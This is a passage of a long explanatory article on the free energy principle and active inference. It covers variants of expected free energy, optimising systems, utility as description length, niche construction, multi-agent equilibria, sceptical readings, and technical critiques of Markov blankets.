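Expected free energy = Σ q(o, s | π) [ln q(s | π) − ln c(o, s)]

The free energy of the future contains the agent's belief after the observation, as variational free energy does, while expected free energy contains the belief before it. The two quantities differ by exactly the expected information gain. The free energy of the future penalises a change of belief as complexity, and it is an upper bound on the expected surprisal of future outcomes. Expected free energy rewards the same change and generally lies below that surprisal, so minimising it can move it further from the surprisal. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in expected free energy "by construction".

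They describe an agent that minimises the free energy of the future as one that explores as little as possible. The food example suggests a qualification, because such an agent would also consult the cue if it planned with belief updates and its updated beliefs were exact. Its free energy of the future would then equal the total cost in the table, which is 3.22 for guessing and 2.12 for the cue. It would still ignore the die.

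Millidge and colleagues propose replacing expected free energy with the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. The new quantity keeps the information term. Unlike expected free energy, it becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so a single quantity can govern both perception and planning. But the agent is no longer averse to ambiguity. For the thermometer agent, the new score is the risk column alone, 0.340 and 0.081.

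Champion and colleagues ask which of four versions of expected free energy could serve as the definition from which the others follow. The first combines risk over observations with ambiguity, the second combines risk over states with ambiguity, the third combines preferences with information gain, and the fourth combines the entropy of future states with an expected energy. If the first is the definition, the other three can be recovered as equalities or bounds, but nobody has given a rigorous reason for starting there. The second can be justified by starting from an agent that reaches its preferred states, but only the fourth version follows from it, so the version with information gain is not recovered.

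De Vries and others have since tried to formulate planning as the minimisation of variational free energy again. They stated their central theorem in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), and Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) developed it in a later paper with the same title. They keep the definition of free energy but change the agent's generative model, multiplying it by the agent's preferences and by several "epistemic priors", which raise the probability of informative futures. One of these priors gives each plan a weight of exp(H[q(s | π)]), which favours plans that leave many future states possible. Another favours states with predictable observations, and a third favours observations from which the agent would learn about its model's parameters.

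Each prior supplies one missing term of the formula. Free energy contains the negative logarithm of the model, so the first prior contributes −H[q(s | π)], which turns a simple preference for certain states into risk. The second contributes ambiguity and the third novelty. The free energy of the enlarged model is the average expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity term, which penalises plans for relying on a future that is unlikely under the agent's model. De Vries concludes that choosing plans by expected free energy "does not introduce a new principle".

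That conclusion is too strong if it means that the information term now has an independent justification. Nuijten and colleagues say that they constructed the priors to produce the desired formula. One could do the same for any score by giving each plan a prior weight of exp(−score). The epistemic priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs that the agent is still working out. The agent therefore has to find beliefs that are consistent with the priors those beliefs generate. Nuijten and colleagues found that standard optimisation did this reliably in their tests.

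More clearly, the construction has the practical benefit of letting engineers use general-purpose variational inference methods for planning. In one of the mazes in their study, Nuijten and colleagues' agent consulted the cue in every run, while two otherwise similar planners without the priors never did. Nuijten and colleagues take this to show that the priors are necessary for seeking information. But in those two planners, a future action could depend on the agent's location but not on what the cue had shown, so they resemble the agent with fixed lists in the food example.

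*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) found that, in a maze with random transitions, the advantage of *Sophisticated Inference* came from combining a drive to seek information with future actions that depend on future states. Neither was enough alone. The paper argues that the advantage need not come from the method's tree search.

Ordinary free energy rewards randomness in the agent's own actions. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) corrects for this by adding an entropy adjustment to the original free energy at every step. The resulting planning objective is no longer quite the quantity that governs perception.

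De Vries also connects the epistemic priors to the precise agents of Da Costa and colleagues. In a large agent made of many smaller ones, fast internal fluctuations average out, and the agent responds almost deterministically. The remaining uncertainty is about the environment, and the agent can reduce it by investigating. De Vries says only that the priors achieve "a similar effect" in an artificial agent, not that large agents must have them.

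## Agent and environment as one optimising system

Active inference draws a boundary around an agent and models how the agent chooses. Alex Flint, who writes on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they work), leaves the boundary out. Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way.

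Flint's main example is a group of people building a house in a sealed chamber, with materials, food, a power source and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day. The basin of attraction contains every arrangement with living builders and usable materials, and the targets are the arrangements in which the materials form the house. The optimising system is the whole chamber, including the materials.

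A satellite stays in its new orbit after a nudge, so it is not an optimising system. A rock on a beach is not one either, because it keeps its shape but only remains in configurations it already occupies. Flint's account differs here from the free energy principle, which starts from persistence. In the steady-state version of the principle, the likely states are those a system usually occupies, whereas an optimising system, such as builders at work on a house, may be moving towards a state that has never existed.

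Flint compares optimising systems by how much disturbance they tolerate, how easily a small change gives them a new target, and whether the part that optimises can be separated from what it optimises. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley will still get there after a push, but a fence will stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system overcome the fence too, but one flipped bit in the robot's memory may make it send the ball uphill. The robot is clearly the part that optimises. A tree has no such part, since it can regrow from a cut trunk and every cell carries its DNA. Flint would therefore drop the word "optimiser" and ask only whether the whole system optimises.

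### Utility as code length

Flint's definition does not include a measure of progress towards the target. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, measures it in bits. The most efficient code for a probability distribution gives each state a string whose length is −log₂ of its probability, so common states get short strings and rare ones get long strings. Under a code designed for a world that probably contains a house, a pile of timber takes more bits to describe than a finished house. Building the house therefore shortens the description of the world.

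Let M2 be the model the code is designed for, and M1 the distribution of world states that the agent's choices produce. The average description length is

−Σ P(x | M1) log₂ P(x | M2)

Wentworth proves that minimising this length is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Given a utility function u over finitely many states, set

ln P(x | M2) = a u(x) + b

where a is any positive number and b is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Averaged over M1, the left side is the description length with its sign reversed (in nats), and the right side is a times the expected utility, plus b. Since a and b are the same for every choice, the choice with the highest expected utility also gives the shortest average description. The converse is immediate, because one can treat the negative of any code length as a utility.

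Suppose a finished house has utility 2, a bare frame 1 and a pile of timber 0. With a = ln 2, M2 gives them probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The code lengths are 0.807, 1.807 and 2.807 bits, so each unit of utility saves one bit. A client can hire one of three crews or nobody:

| Choice | Chances of house, frame, timber | Expected utility | Average bits | Entropy of M1 | KL(M1 \|\| M2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
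| Reliable crew | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.807 | 0 | 0.807 |
| Risky crew | 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 1.5 | 1.307 | 0.811 | 0.496 |
| Erratic crew | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 1.429 | 1.379 | 1.379 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2.807 | 0 | 2.807 |

The average length is the entropy of M1 plus the KL divergence of M1 from M2. Wentworth interprets these terms as two aims, making the world more predictable and making it look like M2. If the entropy is fixed, as Wentworth suggests it is in thermodynamics, only the second aim remains. The entropy does change in the table, and minimising the KL divergence alone would select the erratic crew, which matches M2 exactly but leaves the client without a house three times in seven.

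Wentworth fixes this by including more in the description of the world. In this example, the state can include the roll of a 28-sided die, which is rolled whichever crew is chosen and determines what the risky and erratic crews produce. M2 treats all rolls as equally likely whatever gets built. The entropy is then log₂ 28 for every choice, and the KL divergences become 0.807, 1.307, 1.379 and 2.807, the same as the average bits. But this changes what "looking like M2" means. The erratic crew still produces houses, frames and timber in M2's proportions, but it no longer counts as a match because its results depend on the die.

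Commenters raised two other difficulties. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a code has a shortest string, whereas a utility that grows with the number of paperclips has no maximum. Wentworth answered that one can take the limit of a series of finite worlds, in which every description becomes infinitely long but the differences between descriptions stay finite. localdeity doubted that bits measure difficulty. When ten heavy rocks have to go into a wall of a hundred cubby-holes, filling the top row narrows the possibilities as much as filling the bottom row but takes more work. Wentworth replied that the energy spent on lifting could have shortened the description of something else. This reply includes the rest of the world in the calculation, so the bits for the rocks alone do not measure the effort.

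### How far the link to Friston holds

Wentworth wrote that "in all likelihood, Karl Friston has already said all this". The commenter mattmacdermott confirmed part of this by pointing out that the average description length has the same form as the preference term in expected free energy. Friston also often builds preferences by exponentiating a utility function and rescaling it, which is how Wentworth builds M2.

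The rest of the comparison is less close:

| | Variational free energy | Average description length | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The observation and the generative model | The target model M2 | The preferences and the generative model |
| Changed | The agent's belief | The choice, and through it M1 | The plan |
| Averaged over | The agent's belief | World states, as an outside observer would predict them | The agent's own predictions |
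| Beliefs about hidden states | The belief being improved | None | Predicted beliefs before and after each observation |

M1 is an observer's account of what happens, and M2 describes where things are heading. Wentworth stresses that neither is the optimiser's own model of the world, and that there need not be a distinct optimiser at all. A tree could therefore lower the description length without representing anything. Wentworth expects that a system can lower it only so much before its choices have to depend on its surroundings, which would require knowledge of its own. This is still a hypothesis, and another commenter, Thomas Kwa, offered $5,000 for a theorem showing that systems which steer distant parts of the world very probably contain a world model and a search process.

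The average description length corresponds only to the energy part of variational free energy. The KL divergence is a closer match because it also subtracts an entropy. In expected free energy, this divergence is the risk. It equals the preference cost minus an entropy, which is the sum of ambiguity and expected information gain.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call the preference cost an evidence objective and the KL divergence a divergence objective. An agent with an evidence objective narrows its possible futures around the best outcome, while one with a divergence objective keeps them as broad as its preferences allow. In a numerical test with two preferred regions, centred on 1 and 4, the evidence objective produced a single sharp spike, while the divergence objective reproduced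 both regions almost exactly. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) makes a similar comparison with expected free energy, and finds that the divergence objective gives an agent an extra incentive to keep its options open.

Millidge and colleagues show that a drive to seek information appears when an objective rewards entropy and the model contains hidden states. Wentworth's cost has neither feature, so it covers the goals of an active inference agent but not its curiosity. Strengthening the preferences by multiplying every utility by three leaves the ranking by description length unchanged, but the reliable crew then has the lower KL divergence, at 0.190 bits against 0.525 for the erratic one.

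### Paths worn by walking

In both Wentworth's account and the planning loop of active inference, the target stays fixed and the agent adjusts. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, simulated an environment that also adjusts. They modelled a "desire path", the track that appears across a park when enough people cut the corner.

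An agent starts in one corner of an 8 × 8 grid and has to reach another, preferably without stepping on closed squares. It sees only its own position and whether the square under it is open or closed, and it plans one move ahead. For each square, it keeps counts of "open" and "closed" observations and turns them into probabilities. The smaller the starting counts, the faster it learns. If both counts start at 1/8, one "closed" observation raises the probability of "closed" from 0.5 to 0.9, but if both start at 2, it rises only to 0.6.

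The grid has counts too, and they determine how likely each square is to appear open. Every visit adds one to the square's "open" count, so walking on a closed square gradually opens it. The higher the starting counts, the less each visit changes the grid. The agent's model doesn't include this effect, so the agent doesn't intend any path it creates.

After four trials of 16 moves each, the combinations had produced different results:

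- The fast learner in the rigid grid found the existing open path and kept to it.
- The fast learner in the malleable grid took the same path. Its first steps had begun to open a shortcut, but it never went back to squares it had found closed, so it did not discover this.
- The slow learner in the rigid grid failed to learn an open path.
- The slow learner in the malleable grid kept walking straight at the target until it had worn a new path.

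Bruineberg and colleagues followed free energy over 32 trials. They conclude that agent and environment settle together, and that the minimum of free energy is a property of the pair and need not be the point where the agent is best adapted to a given world. However, although mutual adaptation gave the stubborn agent its shortcut, the fast learner reached the lowest free energy in the rigid grid, where the agent did nearly all the adapting. In the malleable grid, the fast learner's free energy rose sharply at first because its own steps kept changing what it was trying to predict.

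The simulation also falls short of Flint's definition. The starting counts vary between runs, but no run includes blocking a half-worn path to test whether the agent and environment recover it.

### Whether an environment learns

Bruineberg and colleagues describe the grid as learning about the agent, because both use the same kind of counting. Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2018) generalise this in *A variational approach to niche construction*. Niche construction is biologists' term for how organisms alter their own and others' surroundings, as beavers do with dams. Constant and colleagues rely on the symmetry of the Markov blanket to treat the agent's actions as the environment's sensations, and conclude that organism and niche must be "inferring each other".

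They add a lemma stating that when internal and external states synchronise, both sides' free energies are jointly at a minimum. Their proof, which they call heuristic, covers the case where the two sides mirror each other exactly, and they extend it informally to unlike systems. They illustrate the lemma with two simulated songbirds that take turns singing. The birds' songs synchronise when they can hear each other and drift apart otherwise. In a related simulation, the bird with less precise beliefs learns from the other. But each bird's environment is another bird with its own generative model, so the example cannot show that an environment without one, such as a lawn, makes inferences.

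The objection is that "learning" here means no more than keeping a trace. Bruineberg and colleagues concede that their grid is "merely reactive", in that it forms no expectations about the agent and does not lure it into particular behaviour. Suppose their rule were changed so that each visit added one to the "closed" count instead, as when heavy use turns a track to mud. The grid would record the agent's habits just as accurately, and so would "learn" just as much, but it would become steadily worse for the agent. The agent and niche therefore come to fit because of the separate assumption that walking opens squares, not because of the counting rule. *Extended active inference* uses "learning" even more loosely, describing a niche's model of the creatures it is "trying to learn about".

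The objection still allows a weaker claim, that surroundings can store information that organisms use. In a Brazilian forest, young capuchin monkeys learn to crack palm nuts partly by watching adults and partly from the stones, shell fragments and oily residues that adults leave behind. These traces last for years and draw the young to the right places and tools. Constant and colleagues argue that such traces reduce what each animal has to work out for itself, which does not require the stones to hold beliefs.

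Researchers also dispute whether niche construction tends to help the organisms that do it. Critics say that altered surroundings can lower reproductive success as well as raise it, and Richard Dawkins dismisses most such effects as by-products. Constant and colleagues reply that organisms act on expectations shaped by natural selection, so the changes they make should suit them on average. This argument works better for intended effects, such as a dam, than for unintended ones. Constant and colleagues also acknowledge that their account so far covers only positive feedback and has yet to be tested in ecologically realistic conditions.

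### Several agents

The symmetry becomes plausible when the environment consists of other agents, because each of them may really be modelling the rest. Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Energy Equilibria*, treat this as a problem in game theory. Each agent minimises a free energy that measures how far its beliefs about the future diverge from its preferences. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes a free-energy equilibrium as a joint policy in which every agent is minimising its own expected free energy. This resembles a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

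Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to clear snow from a shared path. Each gives a preference of 0.6 to the other clearing it alone, 0.3 to both clearing it, 0.08 to neither and 0.02 to clearing it alone. They each try to minimise the negative logarithm of their preference for the outcome, which is 0.51, 1.20, 2.53 or 3.91 nats respectively. Whatever one neighbour does, the other does better by not clearing the path, so the only equilibrium in definite choices is for neither to clear it. Each then scores 2.53 nats, although each would have scored 1.20 if both had cleared it.

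If the neighbours can randomise and each minimises the KL divergence of predicted from preferred outcomes, each stays indoors about 77 per cent of the time and scores 1.28, which is still worse than 1.20. Hyland and colleagues propose studying cooperation through this kind of gap between separate and joint minimisation. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* also warns that a game may have many equilibria, and that a group may settle into one in which a few agents control the others in ways that harm them.

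Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, prove that stationary points of a collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria when agents have bounded rationality and only local information. A stationary point need not be the lowest point, so this does not imply that the group does as well as it could. The link to games also rests partly on defining an agent's utility as its negative free energy, as *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) does in developing the same framework.

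Hoey (2021), in *Equality and Freedom as Uncertainty in Groups*, makes the stronger claim that at equilibrium each member experiences the least surprise when dealing with its own group. Modelling capacity here means flexibility, or how many different sets of observations a model can accommodate. A flexible member is easier for the group to accommodate, but needs a more complex model that is harder to learn. Hoey derives a burden of 1/σ² for the group and 2σ + 2σ³/3 for the individual, where σ is the spread of the member's model. Their sum is lowest when σ is about 0.84. When the group's term is weighted by 100 to represent a larger group, the sum is lowest at about 2.4, so members of large groups need more flexible models.

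The derivation treats the rest of the group as a single agent, uses normal distributions with arbitrarily chosen values, and assumes both sides start at equilibrium. It therefore identifies the best flexibility for a group that has already settled, but does not show that groups settle or that every member benefits. Hoey also acknowledges that a group may keep its own members unsurprised while raising free energy outside it.

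## The sceptical view: a definition or a modelling tool

Friston and colleagues concede that no experiment could refute the free energy principle as a piece of mathematics, and sceptics build on that concession. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that the principle is true by definition and does not help anyone understand brains or control systems.

Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the brain, accepts some related ideas. He thinks the cortex, together with the thalamus, has a generative model that predicts sensory input and changes when its predictions fail. Someone who sees a ball land without bouncing will expect no bounce next time. This is a claim about one part of the brain, and it could be false. He doesn't mind if the calculations involve a term called variational free energy, but he objects to the free energy principle as a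 theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate.

### True by definition

A proved theorem contains only what its premises already imply. Byrnes loosely summarises the premises of the free energy principle as saying that something keeps its body intact and its internal conditions stable. Anything that follows from the principle therefore follows from those premises, and one can derive it without mentioning free energy.

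This suggests that any claim that the principle implies organisms do X can be checked by imagining a very simple thing that keeps itself intact without doing X. In the comments on the post, Byrnes applies this test to the claim that an agent learns an internal model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. An organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings would have nothing to learn and no machinery for learning, yet the principle would still apply to it. Learning is therefore a separate hypothesis about particular organisms. A proponent could reply that such an organism still encodes a belief, because a fixed internal state can stand for unchanging surroundings, but then encoding a belief doesn't require learning, which is Byrnes's point.

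Byrnes accepts that some tautologies are useful, and gives Noether's theorem as an example. It states that every symmetry in the laws of physics has a corresponding conserved quantity. He thinks the easiest way to prove from first principles that a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum would be to prove Noether's theorem along the way, and that people who tried to avoid the theorem would keep encountering it. But he has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

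One commenter replied that the same complaints would count against Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of physics that is also close to a tautology and applies to both atoms and stars. Byrnes answered that Hamiltonian mechanics passes his test because anyone who does quantum mechanics needs it. But he added that nobody would say stars burn hydrogen *because of* Hamiltonian mechanics, and he thinks claims about what the free energy principle makes agents do often have the same flaw.

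Byrnes also objects that the principle applies equally to bacteria and human brains. He wants to know how curiosity works, or why one particular brain region sends signals to another, and studying bacteria helps little with either. Generality alone is a weak reason to reject the principle, since natural selection also applies to both and still helps biologists work out what organs are for. However, natural selection is a claim about the world that could have been false.

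### The thermostat questions

Byrnes uses a short quiz about a thermostat to test whether the theory's language helps. A metal coil in the thermostat moves with the temperature and switches on a heater when it passes a set point. Engineers call this a feedback control system. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" that the room will stay at a constant temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the coil is sticky, if two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate or an OR gate, or if the heater can turn on only once an hour.

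Thinking in terms of feedback gives quick answers. Suppose it is cold outside and the set point is 20°C, or 18°C and 21°C when there are two thermostats:

- With a sticky spring, the heater switches on late and off late, so the temperature swings further above and below 20°C.
- With an AND gate, the heater runs only when both thermostats call for heat, so the room stays near 18°C.
- With an OR gate, the heater runs when either calls for heat, so the room stays near 21°C.
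- If the heater can turn on only once an hour, the room may cool well below 20°C before the next start.

The answers are harder to reach by thinking about predictions. One thermostat "predicts" 18°C and the other 21°C. A common way to combine equally confident predictions is to multiply their probability distributions. If both are normal, the result is centred on 19.5°C, but neither gate keeps the room at that temperature. A modeller can get the right answer by including the gate in the model, but this requires knowing what the gate does, which was the original question.

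Byrnes grants that someone could probably derive the answers from active inference, since a published paper applies it to similar controllers. But he bets that even the people who wrote that paper would answer by thinking about feedback. Nobody has tested this, and his other evidence is his own experience of designing a complicated control system and working with engineers who never mentioned active inference. The quiz also measures only how easy a description is to use, and a correct description can be hard to use.

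Byrnes also objects that the theory's language hides a real difference between systems that predict and systems that do not. He defines prediction in the ordinary sense as producing a signal now that is optimised to match another signal later. A weather-forecasting computer does this, but a thermostat does not. If both "predict", the word no longer distinguishes what he considers special about the cortex, which can build explicit models and consult them to plan. He also argues that prediction and action need different learning signals, so a single equation for both obscures how the brain works.

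### Groundwork and a testable theory

Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, answered Byrnes within days in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He agrees that the principle is a mathematical tool and points out that its proponents also compare it to Noether's theorem. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he writes that the principle "sets the stage" for active inference, which he calls "far from a tautology".

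Leventov separates active inference from the free energy principle because they concern different beliefs. In the path-based version of the principle, a thing's internal states encode what its surroundings are doing over the same period. An agent that plans also needs beliefs about the future, including preferences. Leventov is not convinced by the passage in which Friston and colleagues move from the first kind of belief to the second. He therefore treats active inference as "merely inspired by" the principle, with preferences and the drive to act on them as additional assumptions.

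This makes active inference testable but also means that a proof of the principle is no evidence for active inference. Byrnes could accept most of this, since he objects to the principle and already counts specific hypotheses about the cortex as substantive.

On control systems, Leventov replies that thinking in terms of feedback works well for devices that engineers designed, but is very incomplete for brains and neural networks, which are grown or trained. This is a fair limit on what the thermostat quiz shows, since everyone knows how a thermostat is wired. He thinks a general framework is especially valuable for discussing future AI systems whose design nobody yet knows. As an example of the theory's usefulness, he gives DishBrain, an experiment in which cultured neurons apparently learned to play the video game *Pong* under feedback based on active inference. He says it is "arguably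 hard" to make sense of the result in other terms, though he accepts that it should be possible.

They also disagree about a lizard that moves somewhere warm when it is cold and somewhere cool when it is hot. Byrnes supposes that its brain runs reinforcement learning, with temperature as the reward, and sees no benefit in adding that the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature. Leventov answers that nobody knows which algorithm a real lizard runs, so scientists should find out whether reinforcement learning or active inference predicts its behaviour better. But he also recommends active inference because it includes a form of reinforcement learning as a special case. A lizard that behaved exactly as this form predicts would fit both theories equally well, so only behaviour that this form rules out could favour active inference.

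Leventov's own main doubt is that active inference requires a mind to combine all its beliefs into one coherent probability distribution, which most minds cannot do. He therefore considers active inference "doomed" as a general theory, but still useful, as Newtonian mechanics is.

### Equations without a subject

Philosophers have developed more precise versions of the sceptical view. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, separates the structure of a scientific model from its construal, the interpretation that connects it to something in the world. Without a construal, a set of equations doesn't describe any particular system. For example, Alfred Lotka published equations in 1910 for chemical reactions that catalyse themselves, and in 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied, and their prey had declined, when fishing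 almost stopped during the First World War.

Andrews proposes using "free energy principle" only for the mathematical structure and "FEP models" for the structure with an interpretation added. Asking whether the structure is true, or demanding that it make falsifiable predictions, is then a category error. FEP models can still be right or wrong, and researchers have to test each one separately. Writers have drawn both materialism and dualism from the principle, and have used it to argue both that the mind is in the brain and that it extends beyond the brain. The distinction explains how they could do so, since these views come from the interpretations they added to the mathematics.

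On this account, some of the confusion comes from the history of the mathematics. In the 1950s E. T. Jaynes reinterpreted statistical mechanics as a method of inference, in which quantities such as pressure are knowledge from which one infers microscopic detail. Machine learning researchers later borrowed the physicists' technique of minimising free energy, but the quantity they minimised no longer measured energy. Friston then also interpreted the mathematics as describing systems that change over time. Readers who see "energy" and "steady state" in this literature can easily take them for measurable physical quantities. Andrews calls this mistake reification, which means treating a feature of a model as a feature of the world.

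Andrews agrees with Byrnes that the principle is empty but disagrees about its value. Andrews thinks scientists should treat it like Conway's Game of Life, a simple set of rules for patterns on a grid, which people explored without first asking what evidence supported it. The principle does have premises, however, such as a Markov blanket and a steady state, and the claim that a particular cell satisfies them could be false.

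### Whose model it is

A different deflationary view is that the models belong to scientists rather than to organisms. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues that writers on the free energy principle confuse the models scientists use to understand organisms with models that organisms supposedly use to navigate the world. Van Es defends instrumentalism, which treats the models as scientists' tools, against realism, which holds that organisms really have them.

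Van Es gives two main arguments against realism. First, under realism so many things count as models that the word becomes trivial. Second, even if an organism implements the mechanisms that the mathematics describes, its internal states only vary with its surroundings and do not represent them. In the earlier example of three coupled variables, the internal variable rises and falls with the external one on average, but nothing in the system uses it as a description. Scientific models, by contrast, depend on social practices that did not exist for most of the history of life.

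Andrews has some sympathy for the conclusion but rejects the argument. Many philosophers deny that scientific models have to represent anything, so a lack of representation would not show that organisms lack models. More seriously, a generative model is only a joint probability distribution, and few would claim that an organism has a model in the sense that a scientist does. This second objection counts against van Es's comparison with science but does not answer the charge of triviality.

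### A map of something that behaves like a map

Some critics accuse the theory of the map-territory fallacy, which is mistaking a scientific model for the thing it describes. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the theory contains two distinct maps. One is the scientist's generative model of a thing and its surroundings together. The other is the belief about those surroundings that the thing's internal states encode. The scientist's model is therefore a map of part of the world that behaves "as if it were a map".

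This answers the charge of confusing the two maps but not the charge of triviality. Ramstead and colleagues count anything that estimates the parameters of a probability distribution as performing Bayesian inference. They also say that any two coupled things estimate each other in a "very trivial sense", so by this standard the room also models the thermostat.

Their second argument is more ambitious. It relies on Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the probability distribution that fits what one knows and assumes the least beyond it. For example, someone who knows only the mean and variance of a room's temperature should choose a normal distribution. Ramstead and colleagues show that minimising free energy is equivalent to maximising entropy under suitable constraints. They conclude that a free energy model is the best possible model of a system, given what the scientist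 knows.

The scientist still has to supply the constraints, and Ramstead and colleagues concede that the specific model does "most of the heavy lifting". If the constraints are wrong, the method gives the best model of some other system. The argument also assumes that things model their surroundings optimally, so it can't show that they do.

*A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2025), by the same three writers, goes further and calls inference "a useful explanatory fiction". In this account, internal states look as if they encode a belief about the surroundings, but they do not encode the generative model, which belongs to the scientist. The writers acknowledge that much of the literature places the generative model in the brain, and say this would arguably be a map-territory fallacy. This brings them close to van Es, although they still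 insist that the theory itself doesn't require the mistake.

Friston defends a stronger reading of "as if". In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, he compares it to an astronomer treating the moon as a sphere. He considers that description exact at the scale of orbits, even though someone landing there would need to know about craters. He argues that inference can likewise be an exact description of the activity of neurons at a suitable scale.

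The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, agrees but adds that such exactness holds only under idealised conditions. Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one side of a U-shaped hollow reaches the same height on the other is true only without friction and air resistance. Kirchhoff thinks the free energy principle is valid in this way, which places it between a literal truth about brains and a mere tool. A commenter objected that ignoring friction removes a physical property, whereas calling neural activity "inference" adds a meaning that was not there. Friston's "as if" avoids the objection only if he means just that the equations match.

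Ramstead has since become more openly critical of the theory's reputation. According to the abstract of his September 2026 talk, in the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), the principle is potentially very valuable but in some ways "has yet to live up to the hype". The abstract adds that the claims made for the principle as physics, as a theory of consciousness and as a metaphysics of mind can hardly all be true.

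### What one may conclude about an agent

Suppose researchers record a bacterium's interior, membrane and surroundings, and find that a free energy model fits. The readings differ in what they may then conclude:

| Reading | What the fit supports | What needs separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | The bacterium keeps itself intact, as everyone knew | That it learns or predicts anything |
| Leventov | The general framework applies to it | That it plans by expected free energy |
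| Andrews | This particular model describes it well | Any other model built on the same mathematics |
| van Es | Its interior varies with its surroundings | That it has a model of its own |
| Ramstead and colleagues | Its interior can be treated as estimating its surroundings | That it literally performs inference |
| Kirchhoff | An idealised version of it performs inference | How closely the real one resembles the ideal |

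The fit does not show, on any of these readings, that the bacterium contains a model it can consult before acting. To show that, researchers would have to examine or interfere with the mechanism. A thermostat and a heating controller that uses weather forecasts may both keep a room near 20°C, and a free energy model could describe either. But a false frost warning will make the controller turn on the heating early, while the thermostat will turn it on only when the room cools.

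## Whether the derivation holds for real systems

Those who dispute what the mathematics means mostly assume that it is correct. Other critics have checked the derivation step by step and tested it on linear systems, where each state's influence is proportional to its value. They can calculate every probability in such a system exactly, so a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

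### Influence and independence

In *Life as we know it*, Friston concluded that a system had a Markov blanket because its inside and outside influenced each other only through sensory and active states. Later papers defined the blanket by conditional independence in the steady-state distribution. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) proved that neither condition implies the other.

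Their proof uses small systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. In one system, the external and internal variables never influence each other directly, and the other eight possible influences all have the same strength, −2/3. Given the sensory and active variables, the external and internal ones still have a correlation of 0.15, so there is no blanket. In another system, the external and internal variables influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, but the blanket is exact.

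Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accepted the result. They replied that the principle applies only where both conditions hold, and conceded that early formulations had not made this explicit. They also acknowledged at least one technical error in the 2019 monograph. They argued that none of this undermines the principle. But requiring both conditions does narrow the principle's scope, since a cell no longer qualifies automatically just because its membrane mediates everything that passes between inside and outside.

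### Why a loop does not make a blanket

In the thermometer loop, the heating switch directly affects only the temperature. Suppose the agent also keeps track of the switch and expects warmth when the heating is on. The switch then influences both sides of the boundary:

temperature now ← switch a few minutes ago → belief now

If the heating went off a minute ago, the room is still fairly warm and the agent still expects it to be. The switch's present position doesn't show that the heating was on until recently, and a noisy reading shows it only in part. The room's warmth is therefore further evidence of what the agent believes, even for someone who already knows the reading and the switch position. In a Bayesian network without loops, the switch would be a single variable, and knowing its value would block this connection between the room and the agent's belief. In a loop, the switch's earlier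 positions are also related to both, so knowing only its present position doesn't block the connection.

Memory creates the same difficulty. A squirrel that remembers where it buried a nut has information about the outside that its present sensations and movements do not contain. An exact blanket over present states rules this out, because it implies that the inside holds no information about the outside beyond what the boundary holds.

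Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) calculated the size of the effect in linear systems with weak couplings in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* Several of them also develop active inference algorithms, so this is criticism from within the field. To a first approximation, the remaining dependence between an external and an internal variable comes from blanket variables that influence both. Each blanket variable contributes a quarter of the product of its influences on the two.

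Suppose every influence in the heating example has the same small strength c, with a minus sign where a belief in warmth turns the heating off, and the four variables are otherwise alike. The formulas then give a correlation of c²/2 between temperature and belief, of which c²/4 remains once the reading and the switch are known. Reducing c makes both numbers smaller, but the blanket still leaves half of the correlation unexplained.

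### How few systems qualify

The derivation also restricts circulation, the part of the flow that moves a system along contours of equal surprisal. If circulation couples the external states to the blanket, the average flow of the external states depends on more than their own surprisal gradient, and the step from surprisal to free energy fails. Aguilera and colleagues therefore looked for weakly coupled systems that have a blanket and whose circulation stays within each of the four groups of states.

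| Pattern of influence | Markov blanket | Circulation stays within each group |
|---|---|---|
| General loop, with all eight permitted influences | Only if the terms happen to cancel | No |
| One-way circle, like the original thermometer loop | Yes, if couplings are weak | No |
| Chain from external to sensory to active to internal, with equal influence in both directions | Yes | Yes |

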